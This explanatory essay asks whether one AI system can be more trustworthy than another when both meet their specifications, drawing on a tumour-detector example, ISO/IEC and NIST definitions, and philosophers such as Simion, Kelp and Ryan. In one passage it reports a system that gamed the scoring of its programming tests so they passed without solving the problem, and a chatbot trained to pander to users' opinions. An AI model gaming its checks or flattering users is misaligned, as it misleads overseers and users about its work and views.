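# Grounds for judging one AI system more trustworthy than another when both meet their specifications

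## What do "meeting a specification" and "trustworthy" mean?

Engineers first judge a system against its specification, the written statement of what the system must do, on which inputs, and how well. People who depend on systems tend to go further, calling one more trustworthy than another even when both have passed every test their makers set. Such comparisons come up often with artificial intelligence (AI), because two AI systems for much the same job can differ greatly in the cases they handle. Whether the comparison is sound depends partly on the facts about the systems and partly on what "meeting a specification" and "trustworthy" mean.

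Suppose a clinic can buy one of two AI systems that look for tumours on scans. The clinic sees 1,000 tumours, 700 of common types and 300 of rare types. The narrow detector's specification requires it to find at least 95% of rare tumours. It finds 291 of the 300, or 97%, and none of the common ones. The broad detector's specification requires it to find at least 90% of all tumours. It finds 644 of the 700 common ones and 276 of the 300 rare ones, or 92% of each. Both raise the same number of false alarms. The example is modelled on a diagnostic case by the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp.

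| | Narrow detector | Broad detector |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | at least 95% of rare tumours | at least 90% of all tumours |
| Common tumours found (of 700) | 0 | 644 |
| Rare tumours found (of 300) | 291 | 276 |
| All tumours found (of 1,000) | 291 | 920 |
| Meets its specification? | yes | yes |

The clinic would miss 709 tumours with the narrow detector and 80 with the broad one. Few people would call the two equally trustworthy as tumour detectors. Yet a buyer who had read the specification could not complain of any defect in the narrow detector, and it does slightly better on rare tumours, finding 15 more.

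### Specification, verification and validation

A specification sets requirements only for the inputs it names. The narrow detector's specification has no requirement for common tumours, so the detector meets it despite finding none of the 700. If the two makers swapped specifications, both products would fail, because the broad detector finds 92% of rare tumours, short of the required 95%, and the narrow detector finds only 291 of 1,000 tumours, far short of 90%. The broad detector would also fail if its makers raised the threshold in their own specification from 90% to 95%, even though its output on every scan would be the same. Whether a system meets its specification depends on both the system and the document, so whoever edits the document can change the result.

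Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, summarizes verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" Verification provides reasons, or in the best case guarantees, for thinking that a system meets its specification. Validation ensures that the specification and the finished system both serve the needs of "the user, developer, or society".

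If the counts in the table are exact, verifying the two detectors only requires comparing 97 with 95 and 92 with 90. Validating them is harder because it depends on what the clinic wants a detector for. A clinic whose radiologists already catch nearly all the common tumours may want a second reader for the rare ones they miss, and the narrow detector would be a sensible purchase, arguably the better of the two. A clinic that wants to screen its scans for tumours of every kind would be wrong to buy the narrow detector, however good its verification results. The parties on Song and colleagues' list can also have different needs. For example, a developer may need a product for the rare-cancer market, while a patient with a common tumour needs that tumour to be found.

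The narrow detector differs from the more familiar case of a system that satisfies the letter of its specification but defeats its purpose. Song and colleagues describe a system that exploited weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, so that its solutions passed the tests without solving the intended problems. They also describe how a chatbot can learn to pander to a user's opinions when its developers train it to produce answers that users approve of. Both systems fail on cases that their specifications were meant to cover. The narrow detector, by contrast, does what its makers intended on every type of tumour they had in mind, and the doubt about it comes from the 700 tumours they left out.

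### Reliability, coverage and robustness

Reliability is the probability that a system performs correctly on the cases it receives, under stated conditions, so it depends on which cases count. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a joint vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. Under that definition, missing a common tumour doesn't count as a failure for the narrow detector, because nobody required it to find one, and its reliability is 97%. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same definition but adds that reliability is a goal for "overall correctness" under the conditions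 of expected use. If the clinic expects to use the detector on every case it receives, the detector's reliability is 29.1%.

It helps to split the two things that this figure mixes together. Coverage is the share of the cases met in use that a system handles at all. The narrow detector covers 300 tumours in 1,000 and the broad detector covers all of them. The share of tumours found is then coverage multiplied by reliability on the covered cases:

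- narrow detector: 0.30 × 0.97 = 0.291
- broad detector: 1.00 × 0.92 = 0.92

The narrow detector is five percentage points more reliable, measured against its own requirements, but its coverage is seventy points lower. The cases it doesn't cover are ones that users of a tumour detector commonly meet in the clinic.

How much coverage matters depends on the operational profile, an engineers' term for how often each kind of case occurs in actual use. At the clinic, 70% of tumours are common and 30% are rare, so the broad detector finds 92% of them and the narrow detector finds 29.1%. At a referral hospital that received only rare tumours, the ranking would reverse, with the narrow detector finding 97% and the broad one 92%. Testing on rare tumours alone would therefore rank the detectors wrongly for the clinic. NIST does not use the term "operational profile", but it gives similar advice, that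 accuracy measurements should be paired with realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

NIST adds that testers may break results down by segment of the data. This is useful even with the broad detector, because its overall figure of 92% doesn't show how well it finds rare tumours. The figure would be the same if it found all 700 common tumours and only 220 of the 300 rare ones. A system that found every common tumour and only 200 of the rare ones would still meet the specification of 90% overall.

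Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not matter, such as when the clinic switches to another make of scanner. The table doesn't measure robustness, so either detector could keep its percentages on the new scanner or see them halved. ISO/IEC define robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". This softens an older definition that said "any circumstances", which hardly any real system could satisfy. Song and colleagues count both unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make the system fail among those circumstances.

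NIST defines robustness most broadly. It treats robustness and generalizability as one property and includes unanticipated uses, in which a system should at least minimize harm to people. It seems clearer to call the narrow detector's failure to find any common tumours a gap in coverage, although it could count as a lack of robustness under NIST's definition. A change of scanner shouldn't affect whether a tumour shows up in the results, whereas common tumours are a different kind of case from rare ones.

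### Relying on a machine and trusting it

Many philosophers would object to the word "trustworthy" here. People rely on chairs and on the weather, in the sense that they depend on them and suffer if they fail, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, it is widely accepted that trust is more than reliance. Annette Baier held that a person who trusts relies on the other's goodwill. Katherine Hawley explained trust in terms of commitments. Someone who promises to bring lunch and forgets has let a colleague down, whereas it makes sense to feel disappointed, but not betrayed, when a shelf gives way under a vase. Karen Jones concluded that people can at most rely on machinery and can trust only agents, among whom she included firms and government bodies. A tumour detector has neither goodwill nor commitments, so on these accounts nobody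 can trust it. Paul Faulkner, however, recognises a thinner "predictive" trust, which is reliance together with the belief that the thing will do what one relies on it to do. A detector is trustworthy in this predictive sense if people have good grounds to expect that it will do what they depend on it for.

A claim that a system is trustworthy has to include what people depend on it for. Philosophers distinguish trusting someone outright from trusting someone to do a particular thing, and most take the latter to be basic. A surgeon can be extremely trustworthy in the operating theatre and in no other respect. Similarly, the narrow detector deserves a little more reliance than the broad one for finding rare tumours, but far less for finding tumours in general. The question of which is more trustworthy has no definite answer until someone names a task, and each maker's specification defines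 the task in a way that favours its own system.

### What ISO/IEC and NIST mean by "trustworthy"

Standards bodies apply the word "trustworthy" to machines as well as people. ISO/IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". "Verifiable" is broader here than verification in engineering. It covers anything people can measure or demonstrate by objective evidence, and the evidence must show that the system meets expectations. Trust between people is very different. Baier compared it to a fragile plant that may not survive an inspection of its roots, but a product must be open to inspection to count as trustworthy under the ISO/IEC definition.

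Stakeholders' expectations can differ from the specification. Some buyers who have read the specification may expect only what is in it, but the definition refers to stakeholders, and buyers are only some of them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a companion standard, lists the provider, producer and customer of an AI system as separate stakeholder roles, along with partners, relevant authorities and the "AI subject", who in the clinic would be the patient on the scanner. Patients do not read specifications, and one who hears that software has checked her scan for tumours will expect it to have looked for the common ones.

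The list of characteristics that ISO/IEC attach to the definition also indicates that trustworthiness is more than meeting a specification. It gives fifteen examples, including safety, privacy, accuracy, reliability, robustness and transparency, and is open-ended because different characteristics apply in different sectors. Only one of the fifteen, quality, closely matches meeting a specification, since a system's quality is the degree to which its characteristics fulfil requirements. A system can also be trustworthy without meeting its specification. If the threshold in its specification were raised to 95%, the broad detector would fail, but it could still satisfy a clinic that expected it to find nine in ten tumours and had records showing that it did.

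NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems rather than giving a one-line definition. Such systems are valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, which includes keeping harmful bias in check. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and as the base for the other characteristics. Meeting a specification belongs, if anywhere, under validity and reliability, but it is not enough to establish them, because NIST takes its account of validation from an ISO standard that concerns requirements "for a specific intended use or application". The narrow detector meets such requirements in the clinic that wants a second reader for rare tumours, but not in the clinic that wants general screening. In the screening clinic it therefore lacks a necessary condition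 of trustworthiness, even though it meets every line of its specification. A detector that was valid and reliable for its intended use could still lack any of the other six characteristics, for example by exposing patients' records to anyone who asked for them.

Makers would do well to try to close the gap by writing better specifications that include all seven characteristics and every foreseeable case. But Song and colleagues warn that a specification can suit the training and test inputs and still reward unacceptable behaviour in new circumstances, and that people's preferences change and sometimes contradict one another. Makers also need some idea of what belongs in a better specification, and they have to get that idea from the uses and expectations the specification is supposed to serve.

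Neither definition is final. The British standards body BSI lists ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness. Vocabulary* (2022) as current but under review. NIST is revising its voluntary framework. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), the US Commerce Department was preparing "targeted modifications" in February 2026, and the American Bankers Association and eight other groups asked it to keep the framework's core structure.

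ISO/IEC and NIST both expect people to compare systems. ISO/IEC say that one purpose of a shared terminology is to let stakeholders compare products on the market by properties such as trustworthiness and reliability, but their definition of trustworthiness includes no scale for doing so. NIST writes that trustworthiness "ranges across a spectrum and is only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which allows one system to have more of it than another. It leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgement, and concedes that analysing trade-offs can reveal a conflict without settling it. A clinic using this guidance to choose between the two detectors would still have to decide for itself how much 15 more rare tumours weigh against 644 common ones.

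## Can a system do everything its specification asks and still be less trustworthy?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) argue that a system can do everything its designers meant it to do and still be less trustworthy than another system of the same kind. When the clinic complains about the 700 common tumours, the maker of the narrow detector can reply that nobody promised to find them. That reply has some force, because people largely judge one another's trustworthiness by whether they do what they said they would do, but Simion and Kelp argue that it fails for machines.

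### Two detectors that keep all their commitments

The argument starts from Katherine Hawley's account of trustworthiness, which looks better suited to machines than most. Accounts that require goodwill or good character rule out anything without a mind. Hawley requires only that people avoid unfulfilled commitments, which takes being careful about making new commitments and diligent in keeping old ones. Motives don't matter, so someone who keeps her word for fear of embarrassment can be as trustworthy as someone who keeps it out of kindness. Commitments also distinguish trustworthiness from regularity. A person who buys coffee at the same shop every morning is a reliable customer, but she never committed to coming, so the owner has no reason to call her untrustworthy if she stays home one day.

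Machines don't make promises, but Simion and Kelp suggest, on Hawley's behalf, that a machine might still have commitments through its design. Its designers' intentions would determine what those commitments are. A cancer detector would be "committed" to identifying tumours in the way its designers intended, and it would be trustworthy to the extent that it did so.

In the clinic's case, each maker's intentions match its specification, so on this version of the account, being trustworthy means meeting the specification. Both detectors meet theirs, so both fulfill their commitments.

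Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer detector with a design flaw that makes it unable to recognise the simplest, "garden-variety" tumours. They compare it with a normal detector whose design includes them. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system is trustworthy to the extent that it leaves no commitment unfulfilled.
2. A system's commitments are whatever its designers intended it to do.
3. Both detectors work exactly as their designers intended.
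4. Therefore both detectors are equally trustworthy.

Simion and Kelp think the conclusion is wrong, because the first detector should recognise ordinary tumours despite the flaw in its design. The third step is true by stipulation, so one of the first two must be wrong. They call this the problem of bad design.

The case against the conclusion rests on an intuition, and Simion and Kelp report no survey of doctors or patients to support it. Their use of the word "flaw" also helps their case slightly. A flaw is by definition something that ought not to be there, so a reader who accepts the description has already partly accepted that the design should have been different. The clinic's narrow detector is a harder test because its makers left out common tumours on purpose, perhaps for good commercial reasons, and would not call the omission a flaw. Most people would probably still consider it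 the less trustworthy of the two tumour detectors, though less confidently than in Simion and Kelp's case.

### The detector that crashes and the car that refuses

In Simion and Kelp's next case, a detector's design contains an explicit line that makes it crash whenever it meets a garden-variety tumour. This detector still seems less trustworthy than one without the "annoying feature". A defender of the design-based account might say that the first detector's designers overlooked something, and that a fuller account of their intentions would fix the problem. That defence fails here because the designers intended the crash.

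The case raises a further problem for the design-based account. Suppose a bug disables the line that makes the detector crash, so that it finds the common tumours instead. The detector would then be doing something its designers meant it not to do. On the design-based account, the bug would have made it break a commitment and so become less trustworthy, which is absurd.

The remaining case is a self-driving car that accepts no commitments. When a passenger tells it to drive to City Hall, it doesn't take on the task, perhaps by design. Hawley's account is negative, in that people can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments as far as possible, and a car that never accepts a commitment can never break one. On this account, the car should be more trustworthy than one that accepts every trip and completes 95 out of 100, because the second car leaves five commitments unfulfilled. Simion and Kelp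 think that the refusing car is not trustworthy at all, or at the very least is less trustworthy than the car that sometimes fails.

The car case is a weaker objection to Hawley's account of people than to its extension to machines. A friend who says she can't promise to drive anyone to the airport is no less trustworthy for it, and may even be more trustworthy because she is honest about her schedule. She has a life apart from driving people to airports, whereas a car that drives nobody anywhere has nothing else to be good at. Even machines are right to decline some tasks, but the car looks so bad because it declines all of them.

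### Commitments that come with a role

Hawley recognised that people sometimes fail to take on commitments they ought to have taken on. Her answer is that someone who enters a relationship or takes up a social role acquires what she calls meta-commitments, which are commitments to take on further commitments later. For example, a new lifeguard hasn't promised to rescue any particular swimmer, but by taking the job she has committed herself to accepting that responsibility when a swimmer gets into trouble. If she refuses, she can't defend herself by saying that she and the swimmer had never spoken.

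Simion and Kelp consider whether the same answer could work for the detector. Because it belongs to the kind "cancer diagnostic AI", it might have meta-commitments, including one that its design should provide for simple tumours. The flawed detector would then have an unfulfilled commitment and would be less trustworthy than its rival, which is the right result.

They reply that this leaves the source of the meta-commitments unexplained. On the design-based account, a machine's commitments come from its design, so commitments that come with its kind should come from the design of the kind. But kinds don't have designs. Individual detectors and particular models of detector have design plans, but nobody ever drew up a plan for cancer detectors in general. Writing one now wouldn't solve the problem, because an industry committee could leave common tumours out of a standard plan just as easily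 as a single firm could leave them out of its own.

A defender of Hawley could argue that lifeguards acquire meta-commitments by taking a job, and that the nearest equivalent for a detector is its makers' act of putting it on the market. A firm that sells something as a tumour detector arguably takes on whatever buyers may reasonably expect of a supplier of tumour detectors. Simion and Kelp's reply does not apply to this argument, which relies on what people do rather than on a design plan. But the commitments would then belong to the firm, so the argument would show that the firm is untrustworthy for selling the detector under that name, and not that the detector itself is untrustworthy.

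Simion and Kelp want to say that the detector itself falls short. They look for the missing standard in its etiological function, meaning what earlier cancer detectors did that explains why people keep making them. Their cases could refute the design-based account even if etiological function can't supply that standard.

### Faults in the specification itself

Engineers reached a similar view. Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan (1990), in *Evaluation of safety-critical software*, listed both the reliability and the trustworthiness of software as things to test, and counted the methods for testing them among the most controversial issues of the day. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined failure so that a system can fail either because what it delivers does not comply with the specification or because the specification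 did not adequately describe the system's function.

A system can meet its specification and still fail because the specification is faulty. Some specification faults are omissions of something the system needed to do. Others are faults of commission, which Avižienis and colleagues list as misinterpretations, unwarranted assumptions, inconsistencies and typographical mistakes. Users may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences, as when a patient with a clear scan returns with an advanced tumour. Avižienis and colleagues accept that this makes failures "subjective and disputable", since it may take judgement to say whether one has happened. Checking against the specification alone would be easier, but it would never reveal that the specification was wrong.

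Specification faults can also make requirements too strict. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of AAS, a computer system meant to replace the ageing US air traffic control systems. Its original requirements allowed at most 3 seconds of complete outage a year. In 1994 a new contract raised the limit to 5 minutes. They consider the 3-second limit unjustifiably strict, the kind of requirement that raises costs and can make a project fail. They put the money wasted on AAS at $1.5 billion, but blame the failure on the incompetence of organisations rather than on this one limit.

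It is less clear whether the narrow detector's specification contains a fault. Avižienis and colleagues define a system's function as what the system "is intended to do", but they don't settle whose intention counts when intentions differ. If the makers meant to build a general tumour detector and forgot to mention common tumours, the omission is a specification fault. If they meant to build a detector for rare tumours, the specification describes the function correctly, and missing a common tumour isn't a failure. Yet Avižienis and colleagues also write that a service that complies with its specification may be unacceptable to users and thereby reveal a specification fault, which suggests that users' intentions count too. On that reading, a clinic that wants general screening would have found a specification fault even if the makers intended to detect only rare tumours.

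The engineers and Simion and Kelp differ mainly over this ambiguity. Both accept that a system can meet its specification and still be open to criticism. But Simion and Kelp judge the detector by what cancer detectors are for, while the engineers judge it by what somebody intends this one to do. If a clinic bought the narrow detector as a second reader for rare tumours, it would have no complaint on the engineers' view. On Simion and Kelp's view, the detector would still fall short as a cancer detector, even if it suited the clinic.

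Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", and trust as accepted dependence. A system should be dependable enough for the dependence that others place on it. The narrow detector is dependable enough for a clinic that wants a second reader for rare tumours, but not for one that wants general screening.

Their classification also shows why the detector that crashes is better than it first seems. They call a failure a halt failure when the system stops altogether, and unsignalled when the system gives no warning of it. A detector that crashes on a common tumour alerts the radiologist to a problem, provided that she notices the crash. The narrow detector reports the same scan as clear and gives her no reason to look again. The crashing detector is more annoying, but a patient with a common tumour would be better off with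 it.

### Less useful, or less trustworthy?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object to calling the narrow detector less trustworthy, since it may just be less useful. A hatchback carries less than a lorry, but nobody calls it untrustworthy for that reason. The clinic should prefer the broad detector because it finds more tumours there, but it doesn't follow that the clinic should trust it more.

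Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, discuss a pair of nurseries that shows how such a preference can arise. The nurseries have identical records, except that one of them gives the children a sticker at the end of each week. Parents may reasonably prefer the nursery with the stickers, but it is no more trustworthy than the other. Kelp and Simion then change the example so that one nursery serves more fruit for dessert, while both comply fully with childcare law. This time they think that the preferred nursery may be more trustworthy as well, because moral and social norms, and not only laws, require nurseries to give children healthy food. An extra benefit counts towards trustworthiness when there is an obligation to provide it. (They were answering Dong-yong Choi, who had argued that someone disposed to do more than duty requires is more trustworthy than someone who is not.)

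The sceptic is in effect claiming that the 644 common tumours are like the stickers, while Simion and Kelp claim that they are like the fruit. Both claims predict that we would prefer the broad detector, so we can't use our intuition about the two detectors to choose between the claims. Anyone who claims that the narrow detector is less trustworthy has to show that it ought to find common tumours.

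Usefulness can be separated from trustworthiness without first settling where obligations come from. Suppose two clinics use the narrow detector on the same 1,000 tumours. In the first, every report is marked "rare tumours only", and the radiologists check the scans for common tumours themselves. In the second, the reports just read "no tumour found", and the staff rely on them. The detector contributes the same in each clinic, finding 291 tumours. But the second clinic sends home 700 people with common tumours because it depended on the detector to find those too, which the first clinic did not. The complaint that staff shouldn't have trusted the reports makes sense only in the second clinic.

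So the sceptic is right about the first clinic, where calling the narrow detector untrustworthy would add nothing to saying that it does only part of the job. In the second clinic, "untrustworthy" describes a problem that "less useful" misses. A slow or expensive detector would also be less useful, but everybody would notice the problem, and it would give nobody a false belief about their health. The sceptic might answer that the fault is in the report's wording, not the detector. That may be so, but the sceptic would then be questioning the trustworthiness of the people who wrote and accepted the reports, and could no longer claim that trustworthiness has nothing to do with the case.

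### Can a machine be trustworthy at all?

Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that nobody can trust AI, at least the narrow kind built for specific tasks, and so no such system is trustworthy, however well it performs. The European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI had proposed that people should trust the technology itself as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan rejects the proposal to trust the technology.

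Ryan breaks trust into five parts. The person who trusts is confident that the other will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it does not happen. She may also feel betrayed if the other lets her down, and she thinks the other acts from goodwill or from a normative commitment to their relationship. AI can meet the first three conditions, but not those of betrayal and motive. Predictive trust does not require the last two, and Ryan replies that it is only reliance. He borrows Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff may rely on him to keep behaving properly, but if he stops, he disappoints them rather than betrays them, because they never trusted him.

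A machine that fails, such as a lift that is out of order, can only disappoint people, as a shelf does when it gives way. AI has no feelings that could move it to care about the people who depend on it, and it cannot bear responsibility for what it does. Ryan considers this inability to bear responsibility a practical danger as well as a conceptual one, since a firm whose "trustworthy" system causes harm may find it easier to blame the system. He compares this to a car manufacturer that shrugs "its metaphorical shoulders" after a crash because the vehicle made its own decisions.

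Another philosopher, Song (2023), agrees in *Network of AI and trustworthy* that trustworthiness requires goodwill, but tries to keep a sense in which current AI can be trustworthy. She attributes trustworthiness to a network of the technology, its designers, the companies involved, and other social and legal institutions. On her account, AI is trustworthy only if the technology is reliable and the other agents in the network are trustworthy. In the clinic's case, the network would include the makers of the detector, the clinic that bought it and any regulator that approved it. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) set out to rethink this account in *Beyond the algorithm* by analysing utility along several dimensions.

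Song also uses the idea of betrayal to argue against Simion and Kelp. If trusting something always involves the possibility of betrayal, and AI can be trustworthy, then it seems that AI can betray people, which she considers an unwelcome result. Kelp and Simion offer several replies, some stronger than others.

One of them challenges the step from trustworthiness to permissible trust with the example of a perfectly trustworthy person whom a jokester has surrounded with misleading evidence of dishonesty. Nobody who saw the evidence ought to trust her, so trustworthiness doesn't imply that trust is permissible. This seems correct but not very damaging, because Song could do without permissibility. The argument about betrayal needs only the possibility of trust, and trusting her would be possible, even if unwise.

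Kelp and Simion's more interesting reply concerns what betrayal is. They use Hawley's example of John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His co-workers may predict that he'll bring them tomorrow and be disappointed if he doesn't, but they aren't entitled to feel betrayed, because he has no duty to bring them. Betrayal seems to depend on expecting that someone *should* do something, not just that they *will*. If so, they argue, AI can betray people after all, because it has functions and there are facts about how it should work.

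Ryan's example of a lift challenges this. A lift has a function too, and people who press the button expect that it should arrive, not just that it will. Yet they don't feel betrayed when it is out of order. It is much more plausible that betrayal requires more than a disappointed expectation about what should happen, such as an agent who could have acted otherwise and can answer for it, than that people are wrong not to feel betrayed by lifts. A claim about how a machine should work can support a judgement that it works badly, but is not enough to support resentment.

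Kelp and Simion also argue that people could trust machines even if machines can't betray anyone. People ordinarily say that they trust their own nearly new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's battered one that hasn't passed a safety test in years. Anyone who ties trust to betrayal must explain why these speakers are mistaken. Kelp and Simion also mention the motto "In God we trust", since believers may trust God while thinking it impossible that he would betray them. The motto is better evidence because it suggests that trust might not need the risk of betrayal. The talk about cars is weaker, since Ryan can grant that people say such things and hold that "rely on" would express what they mean.

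Kelp and Simion say that an account of trustworthiness now has to allow for trustworthy AI. They write that some systems diagnose certain cancers much better than human doctors do, and that patients will lose out if they refuse to trust these systems. That is a reason to want people to use good diagnostic systems, but not much of a reason to think the systems are trustworthy in the sense that friends are. Ryan has a practical concern on the other side, about responsibility, but neither concern can settle what trustworthiness is.

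They do better against Song's network. It is not obviously less strange to say that a network betrayed a patient than to say that a detector did. A network can also be unjust even when each of its human members has goodwill and each of its machines is reliable, as systemic racism and sexism show, and Song's conditions would have people trust such a network. A similar failure could happen in the clinic without any injustice. Even if the makers meet their specification and describe it honestly, the regulator checks the figures honestly, and the clinic follows the instructions in good faith, the 700 patients with common tumours could still go home with clear results, because each party assumed that somebody else was looking for those tumours.

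If Ryan is right, the clinic should stop calling either detector trustworthy, but it can keep most of its comparison. AI can satisfy the confidence, competence and vulnerability parts of trust, and these are enough for the clinic to say that it has better grounds for relying on the broad detector to find tumours. The counts of 920 and 291 stay the same, and patients with common tumours are just as vulnerable whether the clinic trusts a detector or merely relies on it.

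The clinic does lose its grievance against the machine, but it now has one against the people who built, described, sold and bought it. This may be an improvement, because a firm that advertised the narrow detector as a general tumour detector, knowing that most tumours in clinics are common, would deserve much less trust than a firm that labelled it "rare tumours only". Comparing only the detectors would miss this difference, since the two firms could be selling identical software.

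The specification still doesn't decide the matter if we call systems "reliable" instead of "trustworthy". Song requires the technology in the network to be reliable, but the narrow detector's reliability is 97% or 29.1% depending on which tumours count. Song or Ryan would have to say which tumours count, and would need a reason from outside the specification.

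## Where does a standard wider than the specification come from?

Simion and Kelp look for a standard wider than the specification in the history of tumour detectors. If hospitals kept buying them because they found common tumours, then finding common tumours is arguably part of what a tumour detector is for. One of their critics looks instead to the practice of diagnosis, in which the software takes over part of a doctor's job. The law also has standards for products that match their makers' designs but still hurt people. The narrow detector can fail each of these standards, but under different conditions.

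### Design functions and etiological functions

For Simion and Kelp, being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. They think a detector has obligations, even though it has made no promises, because it has functions. Anything with a function can work properly or badly. A heart that beats at an abnormal rate is malfunctioning, and so is a washing machine that leaves clothes dirty, so there are facts about how hearts and washing machines should work. A machine's obligations come from facts of this kind.

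Functions come from design or from history. A design function is whatever the designers intended the thing to do, whether or not it succeeds. Simion and Kelp point out that the Museum of Failed Inventions is full of objects that never fulfilled their design functions. An etiological function, the kind that comes from history, depends on past success. Hearts kept our ancestors alive by pumping blood, which is part of why hearts still exist. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's function, although nobody designed it. A kitchen knife has both kinds of function, since its maker meant it to cut and people keep making knives because earlier ones cut.

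A thing that works as its designers intended usually also does what its history requires, but a badly designed thing can do the first without the second. Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological norms, which come from the thing's history, then override the design norms, because reliably fulfilling the function comes first in anything that has one. They add that once somebody discovers a more reliable way for a thing to do its job, designers tend to adopt it in later models.

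Applied to the two detectors, the argument runs as follows:

1. People go on making cancer detectors partly because earlier ones recognised tumours, including common ones.
2. Recognising common tumours is therefore an etiological function of cancer detectors.
3. The narrow detector is a cancer detector, so it has an obligation to recognise common tumours, whatever its makers intended.
4. The narrow detector meets its design obligations but not this one, whereas the broad detector meets both.
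5. A system is more trustworthy the closer it comes to meeting all its obligations, so the broad detector is more trustworthy.

The override rule matters less here than Simion and Kelp suggest. The narrow detector could find common tumours without violating its design, so the norms don't conflict. The detector just has one more obligation than its makers wrote down. The rule does matter for the detector whose designers made it crash when it detects a common tumour, because no machine could follow that instruction and also report the tumour.

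History is a less precise guide to how well a system must perform. Simion and Kelp take proper functioning to mean working in a way that "reliably enough" fulfils the function in normal conditions, but the history of detectors doesn't show whether 92% is reliable enough. If hospitals bought early models that found 70% of common tumours, then 70% was evidently enough to keep detectors in production. This uncertainty doesn't affect the verdict on the narrow detector, which finds none, but it would make a detector that found half hard to judge.

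The account also offers a reason for including the items on lists of trustworthy characteristics, such as NIST's. On Simion and Kelp's view, a characteristic belongs on the list for a particular system if the system needs it to fulfil its functions. Explainability plausibly belongs on the list for credit scoring, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know why to improve their score. Simion and Kelp think a tumour detector can be trustworthy while explaining little to patients, since most patients would understand little of the explanation.

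### Systems that do their job and cause harm

Tumour detectors suit this account because the people who depend on them want exactly what the detectors are for. J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup, two of the philosophers whom Kelp and Simion answer, both raise cases where this isn't so. Carter's example is the YouTube recommender system, which suggests videos to keep people watching. It does this well, which is largely why it still exists. Researchers have also linked it to the disproportionate promotion of conspiracy theories.

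Carter poses a dilemma about which functions create obligations. A cancer detector has a representational function, which is to represent accurately what is on a scan. The recommender has no such function, and neither does AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system for writing computer code. If only representational functions create the relevant obligations, neither system can be trustworthy, which seems right for the recommender but wrong for AlphaCode. If all functions create them, both systems can be trustworthy, no matter how many conspiracy theories the recommender spreads. Kelp and Simion agree that the first option is unattractive and defend the second.

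Nyrup's most troubling case for comparing systems involves two recommenders. The designers of one wanted it to avoid polarising its users, but it reduces polarisation only slightly. The designers of the other cared only about engagement, and it achieves everything they wanted. Only the first fails a design obligation, so the second comes out as more trustworthy. But the first should rank higher, because any success in reducing polarisation ought to count in a system's favour.

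This is a familiar problem with specifications. Raising a threshold can make an unchanged system fail, and adding a worthy goal to a design likewise gives the system another way to fall short. Etiological functions solved the problem for the narrow detector because its history gave it an obligation that its makers had left out. They may not solve it for recommenders, because polarisation became a widespread concern only recently and it is unclear whether recommenders that avoid it have survived any better than those that don't.

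Nyrup also discusses credit-scoring models. Lenders use them to limit defaults, so high overall accuracy explains why lenders keep using them. A model can be highly accurate overall while doing badly for a small minority of applicants, because it treats their data as noise. Tumour detectors could have a similar problem. If hospitals kept buying detectors for their overall detection rate, a detector that missed many rare tumours but made up for it by finding every common one could fulfil its function exactly as well as the broad detector does. Patients with rare tumours would have good reason to object, but they couldn't base their objection on the detector's function.

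### Trustworthy at a task, or as a kind of thing

Kelp and Simion reply that we need to ask what the recommender is supposed to be trustworthy *at*. If it is strongly disposed to keep people watching, it is trustworthy at doing so, and they see nothing wrong with that result. It isn't trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories or at doing what is morally right, because neither is its function.

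Kelp and Simion also distinguish being trustworthy without qualification from being trustworthy as a member of a kind, as in "George is a trustworthy babysitter". If a gang boss orders a killing, a member's disposition to carry it out swiftly counts towards being a trustworthy gang member, however abhorrent the killing is. In the same sense, the recommender can be a trustworthy recommender. They accept that moral norms apply to the situation, but they think these norms govern what people do with the recommender, such as whether they use or modify it, and don't affect how trustworthy it is.

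Distinguishing between tasks helps with Nyrup's pair of recommenders. The one that reduces polarisation a little is somewhat trustworthy at that task, while its rival isn't trustworthy at it at all. But the problem returns when we add up the obligations each recommender meets, as Simion and Kelp do to rank the detectors.

Applying the same distinction to the detectors leads to three verdicts. The narrow detector is slightly more trustworthy at finding rare tumours, not trustworthy at all at finding common ones, and less trustworthy as a cancer detector. These verdicts are consistent, but only the last involves a criticism that the narrow detector's makers would dispute. Being untrustworthy at finding common tumours is not in itself a fault, since the same is true of a toaster. It is a fault in the narrow detector only if finding common tumours is part of being the kind of thing the detector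 is.

The gang member example causes more trouble for Kelp and Simion's account than they seem to think. The boss can trust him to carry out the killing, but his target can't trust him at all. When a thing's function serves one group and another group has to depend on it, we have to say *to whom* it is trustworthy. Suppose hospitals had kept buying tumour detectors only because they shortened radiologists' working days. Saving time would then be the etiological function, and a detector that called every scan clear after one second would fulfil it well. The hospital's finance director might find this detector trustworthy, but no patient should. The function account is right about real tumour detectors only if people make them because they help patients.

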